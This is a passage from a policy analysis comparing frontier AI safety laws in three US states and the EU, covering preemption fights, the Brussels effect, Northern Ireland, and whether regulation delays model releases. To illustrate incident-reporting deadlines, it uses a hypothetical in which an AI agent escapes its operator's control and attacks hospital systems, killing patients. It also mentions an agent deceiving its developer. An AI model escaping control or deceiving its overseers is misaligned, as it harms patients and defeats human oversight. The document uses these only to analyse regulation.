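| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| **Models covered** | Above 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others |
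| **Safety plan** | Developer must write and follow one | Same | Same | Developer must assess and reduce risks; written framework under the Code |
| **Publication** | Safety plan, plus a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus the audit report | Summary of training data; safety documents go to the AI Office, with public summaries under the Code only where necessary |
| **Incident reporting** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
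| **Outside audit** | None | None | Every year | None in the Act; outside evaluation of models under the Code, with exceptions |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes, for staff who work on safety risks | None in this law | Yes, for staff who work on safety risks | Yes, under general EU whistleblower law |
| **Power to stop a model** | None | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
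| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The difference in thresholds currently matters a good deal. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that, as of May 2026, three models had passed 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. On that count, the state laws would cover only OpenAI and xAI. The count is probably too low, because companies rarely publish their computing totals and Epoch has to estimate them. Anthropic, which the count leaves out, published a plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025. The gap in coverage should shrink as models grow. Analysts expect about thirty models above the states' threshold by 2027 and more than two hundred by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety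 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The state laws are stricter than the EU's about public disclosure. They require large developers to publish their safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, while in the EU these documents go mainly to the AI Office.

The states also deal more clearly with unreleased models than the AI Act does, because the Act's research exemption leaves some doubt about them. SB 53 covers a developer once it starts training a large enough model. Every three months, a large developer must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

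### One incident, four sets of deadlines

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the states' threshold and twenty times the EU's. The company sells the model in all four jurisdictions and has signed the Code of Practice.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it learns that an agent running on the model has escaped its operator's control and damaged hospital computer systems in Chicago and Hamburg beyond repair. A patient has died in each city, and the agent is still attacking other hospitals.

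| Deadline | Who must receive a report | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the police | The 24-hour rule in all three states |
| Wednesday 3 March | The EU's AI Office | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours |
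| Thursday 11 March | The AI Office, if the first report did not cover the deaths | Ten days for a death |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

CSIS gives Illinois the same 15-day deadline as California, but the law as passed allows only 72 hours.

In a state report, the company only has to give the date, explain why the event counts as a "critical safety incident", and describe it in plain language. The EU's Code requires much more, including the chain of events and the company's response. It also requires updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

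The states keep incident reports confidential, and each will publish only an anonymised summary once a year, so Californians may learn that a serious incident happened but not which company was responsible.

If the company told nobody, each state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, for a total of $3 million. The EU could fine it up to $600 million, two hundred times as much. A company of this size would hardly notice a $3 million fine, though it might notice the bad publicity.

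The states might not hear about a slightly different incident at all. If a criminal used the model's advice to poison ten people, EU rules would require the company to report the deaths. The state laws would not, because the model did not escape control and there were fewer than fifty victims. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries and presumably far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under SB 53, unless the agent had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Under the EU's Code, a serious cybersecurity breach can be enough by itself to require a report.

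### Washington's attempts to override the states

Under a doctrine called preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject even if it writes no rules of its own. House Republicans tried this in 2025 by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. Republican governors were among those who objected.

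On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

President Trump then tried to bypass Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the plan depended on persuading judges or intimidating states.

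The task force could argue that a state law interferes with trade between states. Crowell & Moring notes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how pigs must be kept if their pork is sold there, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A free speech argument might work better against laws that force companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on their content policies.

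In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a short legislative framework recommending that light federal AI rules replace "cumbersome" state laws, but the framework had no legal force of its own.

None of this has removed the three laws or stopped states from passing new ones. Hochul signed New York's final version the month the framework appeared, and Illinois followed in July. The 2025 moratorium would have given the public no federal protection in place of the state laws, but Congress has since drafted bills that would. The draft Great American AI Act would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years but require large developers to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would go further,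 with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block models. By early December, Congress had passed neither bill.

The three states' laws on advanced models use nearly identical definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, will meet all their deadlines. The usual argument for preemption, that companies cannot cope with fifty different sets of rules, is therefore a weak objection to these laws so far. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless warns that the Illinois law adds to an "emerging patchwork". The objection would become stronger if New York's office wrote its own detailed rules or other states required different audits. Michigan and Massachusetts are considering their own bills.

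The states have also left room for federal rules. California and New York can accept a report made under an equivalent federal law in place of one required by their own laws. Illinois would let a developer follow federal rules instead of its whole act, only if those rules also required independent audits. But California and Illinois bar local governments from regulating advanced models.

### Is America really unregulated?

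Some American states now regulate developers of advanced models, as the EU does. California could fine a developer from January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could. CSIS finds that the state laws and the EU's rules share the same basic elements: a safety framework, some public disclosure, risk assessment and risk reduction. A company that complies with the EU's rules will have done most of the work that California requires.

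The contrast holds up better on enforcement. In *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians, Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK (2026) criticised the American laws for their small penalties and for giving no public body the power to halt a release. The briefing predates Illinois's audit, but the criticism still applies. State officials also lack the AI Office's right to test a model, so they will mostly have to rely on what developers, auditors and whistleblowers tell them.

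The EU's rules for advanced models also cover more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, while the three state laws deal only with catastrophes. The difference matters less to someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics or loss of control, since the state laws cover both.

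## Do EU rules shape AI outside the EU?

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so it already binds most of the leading American developers. Its rules could spread further if companies apply them worldwide, because one process is cheaper than two, or if other governments copy them into their own laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread the "Brussels effect". When EU ministers approved the Act in 2024, they said it could "set a global standard". There is little sign of this yet for advanced models, although the UK has now agreed to apply at least part of the Act in Northern Ireland.

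### Selling into the EU

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company has no office there. It also covers a company outside the EU if somebody in the EU uses its system's output. Legislators wanted to stop European businesses from avoiding the Act by sending sensitive work abroad. Whether a UK company has to comply therefore depends on its dealings with the EU, as the law firm Tughans explains in *Emerging AI laws and regulations*.

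Take a British company that makes hiring software:

| What the company does | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Sorts job applications for employers in Britain only | Nothing |
| Sells the software to an employer in Dublin | The high-risk requirements from December 2027, and a representative in the EU |
| Runs the software in Leeds and sends a shortlist to an employer in Munich | Much the same, because the employer uses the output in the EU |
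| Offers job seekers in France a chatbot | It must make clear that they are talking to a machine |

The chatbot rule already applies. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it and the Act's other transparency rules on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The hiring company can assess its own software, but a British maker of AI medical devices often needs outside certification. The device maker has to get this from a body in the EU, because British bodies lost their power to approve products for the EU market with Brexit.

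If the hiring software runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI keeps the duties that apply to the model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes responsible for the new version only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and very few British companies could afford that much computing.

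Legislators also tried to influence how developers train models abroad. According to a recital, a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU should respect EU copyright law wherever the training took place. British courts have no such rule to apply, which is partly why Getty Images had to drop its claim about training. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and a developer could argue that EU copyright law doesn't apply to training done elsewhere.

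A foreign company may also refuse to cooperate. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores that week, but anyone could still download the weights of its models.

### When should EU rules spread?

Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Bradford's theory to the Commission's draft of the Act. Companies are likely to follow EU rules worldwide if the European market is too valuable to leave, the rules are stricter than those elsewhere, and officials can enforce them. It must also be hard for companies and customers to move out of the EU's reach, and expensive to make a separate European version.

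A hypothetical example shows how costs affect whether a company applies EU rules worldwide. Suppose meeting the rules in Europe costs €50 million, applying them everywhere costs another €20 million, and keeping a separate European version costs another €100 million. The company will apply the rules everywhere, for €70 million instead of €150 million. But if strict safeguards would lose it €300 million in sales outside Europe, it will make the separate version. If it also earns only €100 million in Europe, it will leave that market, because even the separate version would cost €150 million.

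EU rules about training should spread abroad more easily than rules about a finished product's features, because training an advanced model twice would be very expensive, while adding a filter only for European users is cheap. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise expected separate versions to cost more when a rule affects an early stage of development.

Governments have other reasons to follow the EU. They may think its rules are good, or the EU may promote the rules in international negotiations and offer easier trade in return for adopting them. Companies that already comply in Europe may also lobby for the same rules at home, so that their domestic competitors bear the same costs.

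Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected companies and governments to adopt parts of the EU's regime. They thought large American companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to do so. It is too early to test that prediction because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. They also wrote before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models.

### One experiment among several?

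Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the Act will repeat the success of the GDPR, which influenced privacy laws in California and Brazil. Crum prefers the theory of "experimentalist governance", in which governments face a common problem that nobody knows how best to solve. Each tries its own rules, watches what happens elsewhere and borrows what seems to work. The EU is then one participant among several and learns from the others too.

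The GDPR dealt with privacy, a familiar problem with decades of law behind it, while the risks of AI are much less certain. Crum also expects the AI market to be easier to divide than the market for the internet platforms that made the GDPR so influential. A carmaker can install different software in different countries, and a customer can often replace one model with another. Finally, the Act leaves so much to standards, codes and later decisions that another government would have trouble copying it whole. It also sets up separate supervision for high-risk systems and for models.

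The argument about divided markets is convincing for applications but weaker for advanced models, which a few companies train once and sell almost everywhere. Crum also overstates how little the Act covers existential threats. A recital on systemic risk mentions self-replicating models and problems with keeping AI under human control, and companies that follow the Code of Practice must assess the risk of loss of control.

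Experimentalism is also difficult to disprove because it is consistent with governments copying some EU rules and ignoring others, which is what they usually do. The Brussels effect makes a prediction that evidence could more clearly contradict.

Some critics would not welcome a Brussels effect. Crum cites Almada and Radu, who argue that the Act relies on product safety law to protect fundamental rights and that such law is poorly suited to this purpose. Other countries that copied the Act would adopt the same weakness.

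### Do companies follow EU rules elsewhere?

Companies differed on whether to extend GDPR rights to users outside the EU. In 2018 Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them outside the law's scope.

For advanced models, influence seems to have run mostly from the companies to Brussels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety policies that apply worldwide, and they introduced them in 2023 and early 2024, before the Act entered into force. The Code of Practice requires a framework much like these policies.

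Newer documents are also hard to interpret, because California now requires safety plans too. A policy published today may reflect California's law more than the EU's. Companies' model reports to the AI Office stay largely confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the British or American testers get the same evidence.

Some benefits of the Act reach people outside the EU without a company deciding to extend them. A musician in Manchester can read a developer's summary of its training data as easily as one in Milan. If the AI Office makes a company fix a dangerous flaw in a model, the company will probably fix it for everyone, since it would gain little from leaving customers elsewhere exposed. But there seems to be no well-documented case yet of a developer changing an advanced model worldwide because of the Act.

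Companies have shown that they can treat Europe separately. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models with downloadable weights, excludes individuals and companies based in the EU, though Europeans may use products that other companies build on it. In January 2026, after the scandal over Grok's sexual images, X stopped all users from using the chatbot to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It blocked some related functions only in countries where the resulting images are illegal. Regulators in several countries, including Britain, were pressing X at the time, so it is unclear whether EU law caused the worldwide change.

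### Do other governments copy the Act?

The American state laws on advanced models have a lot in common with the EU's rules, but their details suggest American sources. Their computing threshold, for example, is the one in President Biden's 2023 order, not the EU's. The shared elements, such as safety plans and risk assessments, were also in the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul, so American legislators could have included them without drawing on the EU's AI Act.

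EU influence is easier to see in American laws on uses of AI. Much like the AI Act, Colorado's 2024 law regulates "high-risk" systems and gives separate duties to the companies that develop them and those that use them. In 2025, legislators delayed its start date. Texas considered a similar bill but passed a far narrower one. In federal politics, Vice President Vance and others mostly mention European regulation as something to avoid.

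Britain's clearest borrowing from the EU is in cybersecurity, where the government's bill largely follows the newer EU rules. British arguments for an AI law are usually based on domestic problems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, heard about tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities and tools that flag workers for discipline without good reason. Because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses also covers policing and the management of workers, a British law on these harms could end up quite similar to the EU's even if it wasn't copied from it.

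South Korea is a better example of partial copying. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, has special rules for "high-impact" uses, requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, and adds safety duties for models above a computing threshold. But the threshold is 10^26 operations, the American figure, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Japan passed a law in 2025 with no penalties. This mix fits Crum's theory better than Bradford's.

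The EU may now try to spread its ideas by treaty. Uuk reported that in November 2026 Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Any such deal would need compromises with governments that have rejected the Act's approach.

### Northern Ireland

On 10 November 2026 the EU and the UK agreed to add at least part of the AI Act to the EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland. Press coverage in 2024 suggesting that the Act would apply there anyway was premature.

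Annex 2 of the Windsor Framework lists the EU laws that still apply in Northern Ireland to help keep the Irish land border open. If the EU amends one of these laws, the change normally applies automatically, but 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly from at least two parties can ask the British government to block it through the "Stormont Brake". If the EU passes a new law that falls within the framework's scope but doesn't replace one on the list, Article 13(4) requires the UK and the EU to agree before it applies.

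In early 2025, which procedure fitted the AI Act was still open to debate, according to OpenUK (2025), an industry body for open technology. The Commission then formally proposed adding the Act under Article 13(4). A British government spokesperson said the Act's substantive provisions did not yet apply and could not apply without the UK's consent (Irish Legal News, *UK government refuses to be drawn on applying EU AI Act*). In a March 2026 answer, the AI minister described the proposal as applying the Act "to a limited extent" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Officials finished their talks in May (UK Government, *Joint Statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee*, 2026).

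The body that oversees the Brexit withdrawal agreement then adopted the decision in November, as the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026) records. It postponed a decision on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026) is the legal act that changes Annex 2. According to EU Monitor, such decisions bind both sides and set their own start dates.

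British ministers normally need a cross-community vote in the Assembly before they can agree to such an addition. They can go ahead without one in exceptional circumstances, or if the law would create no new regulatory border between Northern Ireland and Great Britain. The second exception would be easier to defend for a narrow addition.

Some EU rules on AI could apply in Northern Ireland even without the November decision. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law, which already applies there. The Assembly's Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee examined this change in August and concluded in its *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the change did not meet the conditions for the Stormont Brake. No one responded to the committee's survey of businesses and the public.

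The lack of interest is understandable. In *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK* (Irish Legal News), Barry Scannell, a lawyer who specialises in AI, called the Commission's proposal "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary" in commercial terms, because companies that planned to sell AI in the EU already had to comply. OpenAI and Google must also follow the EU's rules for AI models to do business in Dublin.

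The decision matters more to companies that sell only within the UK. The Windsor Framework deals mainly with goods, so the decision is most likely to affect AI in physical products. A Belfast company that sells an AI-controlled machine to a factory in Derry might have to meet EU requirements that a Liverpool competitor can ignore when selling in Manchester. The Liverpool company might also have to meet them to sell in Belfast.

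### American pressure on EU digital rules

The Trump administration treats many EU digital rules as trade barriers. In February 2025 the president signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that hurt American technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. In August Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits against countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

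In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the EU in Brussels that it would have to change its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. In December the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Most of these disputes concerned online platforms, competition law and taxes, and AI was a smaller part of them.

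The case that American pressure changed the AI Act rests largely on timing. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, the Commission announced that it would drop its proposed law on AI liability. It proposed the Digital Omnibus five days before Lutnick's visit. Crum, writing in summer 2025, thought American pressure and similar demands from European companies and politicians had contributed to the Commission's willingness to consider a pause.

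The timing is weak evidence that American pressure caused these decisions. The Commission takes weeks to prepare its annual programme, so Vance's speech cannot have caused the decision on liability, although officials may have expected opposition from the new administration. The EU also had strong reasons of its own for the Omnibus. The technical standards were late, and in July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

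The content of the Omnibus is better evidence against decisive American influence, because an American government that had dictated the changes would presumably have asked for different ones. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which affect many European businesses, and kept the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. The Commission also published the Code about three months after the Americans objected to it, and later sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

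Pressure could still affect enforcement, where it would be much harder to detect. If the AI Office found a serious breach at an American developer and accepted promises instead of imposing a fine, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did so because the promises were good enough or because the Commission feared new tariffs. According to Uuk, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement in November 2026.

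## Do stricter rules delay access to new models?

Stricter rules sometimes delay access, but less often than companies and politicians tend to suggest. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) looked at eight years of releases by four American developers and found that about nine in ten reached the EU as early as the United States. Data protection law was usually the main reason for delays. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, though their data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. In Britain, the business secretary's main argument against a testing law is that the country could lose access to new models.

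### Counting the delays

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It uses the American release as the baseline. When a model reached the EU or the UK later, or never arrived, the researchers searched public sources for the most likely reason.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| **All releases delayed or withheld** | 11% (about 41 of 375) | 7% (about 26 of 375) |
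| **Meta's releases delayed or withheld** | About 26% | About 15% |
| **Longest wait for the top-ranked model** | 71 days, for the web app only | None |

GovAI also counts 68 delays and non-releases in total. This seems to count a model twice if both the EU and the UK had to wait for it, since 41 and 26 make 67 and the percentages are rounded. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three are unexplained. With 375 releases and two markets, there were 750 opportunities for a delay or non-release, so the 56 cases attributed mainly to regulation make up about 7.5% of them.

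These percentages give a minor research model from 2019 the same weight as GPT-4. It matters more whether Europeans had to wait for the best model available. The researchers checked this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of the index. The EU waited once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024. People in the EU could not use it through Anthropic's web app for 71 days, but developers there could build products on it from the first day.

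The web app reached Canada even later, in June 2024, although the GDPR does not apply there. A company that launches at home first may have several reasons for launching later elsewhere.

A 71-day wait would leave users further behind the leading models today than it did before. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the faster rate, the score rises about 2.7 points in 71 days, compared with about 1.2 at the slower rate. The 2.7-point rise is slightly more than the gap between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

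### Why data protection law was the main barrier

Language models are trained partly on web pages that contain names, opinions and other details about real people. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using such data, even if the data is public. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that their reasons for using the data outweigh the effect on the people concerned. For several years it was unclear whether training a general-purpose model passed this test.

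The barriers were higher for models that handle images, audio or live video than for text-only models, probably because a face or voice can identify someone and is harder to remove from training data than a name.

Meta's July 2024 decision shows how much access to new models depended on the regulators. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that the company withheld its new models for images and other media from the EU but promised a text-only version of Llama. Because Meta was offering the models under an open licence, European companies that wanted to build on them also lost access. Yet Meta planned to release the same models in Britain, which had kept the GDPR in its own law.

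The text of the law can't explain the difference between the EU and the UK. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to training and running language models. In an earlier example, British users got Google's first chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, but Google postponed the EU launch until July after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not received enough information. But the overall difference is small, at about fifteen releases in eight years.

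Regulators and courts have since settled some of the uncertainty. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, reports that a German court and the Irish regulator both accepted Meta's use of public posts by EU users to train its AI. This may be one reason delays have become rarer. Another may be that the developers have grown from research groups into large businesses, with compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. The researchers found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that any of the four companies had delayed in or withheld from the EU or the UK. The 11% is an average over eight years, so it would be a poor forecast for the next model.

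Meta's rates are more than twice the averages in both markets. All four companies faced the same laws, so much of the difference must come from Meta itself. It trains on its users' posts and often publishes its models' weights, which it can't take back if a regulator later objects. It has also been more willing than its competitors to confront the EU, for example by refusing to sign the Code of Practice.

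Markeviciute went further than the evidence in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, writing that data protection rules were "stalling AI adoption". The researchers measured when models became available, not how many people or businesses used them. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, concluded more modestly that policymakers should consider possible delays when they design and apply rules. Markeviciute adds that the EU is considering changes to make its data rules more workable for AI developers, but is also reviewing its copyright rules, which could create a new barrier.

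### How reliable are the causes?

The researchers had to infer the causes from public sources, which depend partly on what companies choose to disclose. A company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for a delay, and little reason to admit that its product was late or that it had too few chips. This probably makes regulation look somewhat more important than it was. The nine cases with other causes may be those where the company was unusually frank or the reason was obvious.

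The count could also miss some effects of regulation. It covers four large companies that can afford lawyers in Brussels, while a smaller developer might decide not to enter the European market. A company might also release a model on time but without one of its features.

The finding on the AI Act needs the most caution. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement of the Act could create barriers later. The duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten of the study's 96 months, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. Still, it is mildly reassuring that there were no delays in the last five of those months, when companies already knew what the Act required and when enforcement would start.

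Since enforcement began in August 2026, there seems to have been no well-documented case of a developer withholding a model because of the Act. But companies that dislike a rule can also release a model and comply badly. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* suggests that this happens quite often. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, examined the summaries of training data that the Act requires. It found that some were missing and that the published ones had obvious gaps. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version, and none listed the websites it had crawled itself. A count of delayed releases would not include this poor compliance. If the AI Office starts to fine companies for poor summaries, some may delay releases until their paperwork is ready.

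### Would a testing law cost Britain access?

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines and wanted it to cover open-weight models too. She also contrasted the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI each year with AISI's annual budget of £80 million.

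Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty the next day, for fear of losing access to the newest models. According to Constantin, he told the BBC that competition between the United States and China drives much of the race, and that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. He also argued that Britain might need the newest models to defend itself against the dangers they create.

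Reynolds was answering two different proposals. Britain can't slow AI development in California or China by itself, so his point about great powers is a good answer to anyone who wants a British law to do that. It is a weaker answer to Metreweli, because a testing law would only set a condition for selling a model in Britain. Liam Byrne relies on this distinction when he replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in the country. Governments already set such terms for foreign cars and medicines.

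GovAI's figures give Reynolds some support on the separate question of whether developers would accept Britain's terms. Companies do hold models back when they consider a law too risky. They would also give up less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU, because Britain has about 69 million people to the EU's 450 million.

But these companies already operate under a demanding law in Britain. The UK GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, yet under it Britain missed or waited for only 7% of releases and never waited for the top-ranked model. The EU can now fine developers and order them to withdraw a model, and they have not left the EU market. A testing duty might also change fairly little for companies that already let AISI examine their models. For them, the main new risk would be that officials could block a release, so much would depend on how Parliament wrote that power.

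The contrast between the EU and the UK on data protection suggests that unclear rules cause more delay than strict ones. If a law gave testers 30 days, a company could hand over its model 30 days before the planned launch, while its own staff were still testing it, and the launch wouldn't need to move. If the law instead let officials test until they were satisfied, the company couldn't plan a launch date and might well leave Britain until last. The EU and the UK had no enforceable duty of either kind during the study, so its figures can't show how companies would respond.

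### AISI's early access

According to a Guardian report cited by Constantin, officials also fear that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models. Britain could still buy the models but would know less about their dangers in advance. The GovAI study counted only releases to customers, so it does not address this concern.

The fear is reasonable, because AISI depends on companies' goodwill and would be hard to replace. Its testers recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat their hardest hacking test in five hours. Ministers rely on AISI's advice. On 30 November, Byrne asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to improve AI without human involvement. Burnham answered by reading from a letter AISI had just sent him, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development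 (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

But AISI can lose access without any new law. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Britain had no testing law to provoke this, and ministers then spent weeks negotiating to keep AISI's access. Reynolds could argue that the episode shows how easily companies withdraw, while Byrne could argue that it shows why access needs a legal basis. Byrne's reading seems stronger, since a company that refuses a voluntary test today loses nothing in Britain, but under a testing law it would have to give up its British sales.

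The government's own cybersecurity bill also weakens Reynolds's case. If Smith is right that it would let officials inspect and test foreign AI companies, ministers are already taking some of the risk Reynolds warned about. Burnham has not ruled out a law for good either. He wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", but Business Quarter reports that he has left open the option of introducing protections before those talks finish.

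### The American barrier

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two best models. Britain had no AI law of its own, but its users lost access at the same time as users in the EU.

GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The comparison depends on whether one counts cases or considers how disruptive they were. Regulation has affected access far more often, with 56 cases in eight years, but most were delays to new products, and only one is known to have affected the top-ranked model. The American order lasted 18 days and, without warning, took away models that people had already started to use. A hospital can plan around a delayed product much more easily than around one that stops working overnight.

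GovAI's method would also have trouble measuring this barrier. Anthropic shut the models off for Americans too, so Europeans were hardly behind the United States, even though they had lost access completely. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 poses the same problem.

One export order is weak evidence of a lasting trend, but developers had also begun to limit some models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber (a version of OpenAI's model for security work), to selected organisations. If they release more of the strongest models this way, public release dates will be a less reliable guide to what Europeans can use.

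University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) sets out how Britain could secure access to advanced models, drawing on a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski. They think Britain can't build a rival to the leading models. They want the government to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts, and to run advanced models on computers in Britain where it can. Open-weight models could serve as a reserve, but many of the best are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its reserve would both depend on US decisions.

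Woodward and Rogoyski also warn the United States that they expect unexplained restrictions on AI to encourage others to build their own systems. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States might cut off GPS. Britain would find it much harder to afford such a project alone, so for now it can only negotiate over American export controls, though it can change its own rules on testing and data.

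## Has being outside the EU given Britain an advantage in AI?

It probably has, but the advantage looks small so far. Britain doesn't have to apply the AI Act, and its AI companies raise more money than those in France or Germany. But Britain attracted a lot of technology investment before it left the EU, and could have founded AISI as a member. It also lost its vote on EU rules that many British companies still have to follow.

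### The case that AI vindicates Brexit

Sean Thomas argued in a 2024 Spectator article, *Is AI the biggest Brexit benefit?*, that Claude 3 Opus, which he thought might be the best AI in the world, was available in Britain "because we Brexited", while people in the EU had trouble getting it. Anthropic hadn't explained why, but Thomas put at least some of the blame on the GDPR and the new AI Act.

City AM, a London business newspaper, argued in June 2026 that the EU had lost its chance in AI because of regulation, but that Britain could still compete. It said American and Chinese companies were building chips, data centres and AI agents while EU politicians celebrated their AI law. In its view, Brexit spared Britain this "safety first" approach and left it free to find its own strengths. Munchau (2026), in *Rejoining the EU would throttle Britain's AI industry*, calls AI a rare Brexit success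 "precisely because" Britain chose different rules.

Dominic Cummings (2026), who ran the Vote Leave campaign, agrees about the EU but is much more critical of Britain. He wrote in UnHerd that Westminster had refused to do almost any of the useful things Brexit made possible, and had avoided some EU regulations only through "inertia". On this account, Britain gained by doing nothing while the EU made a mistake.

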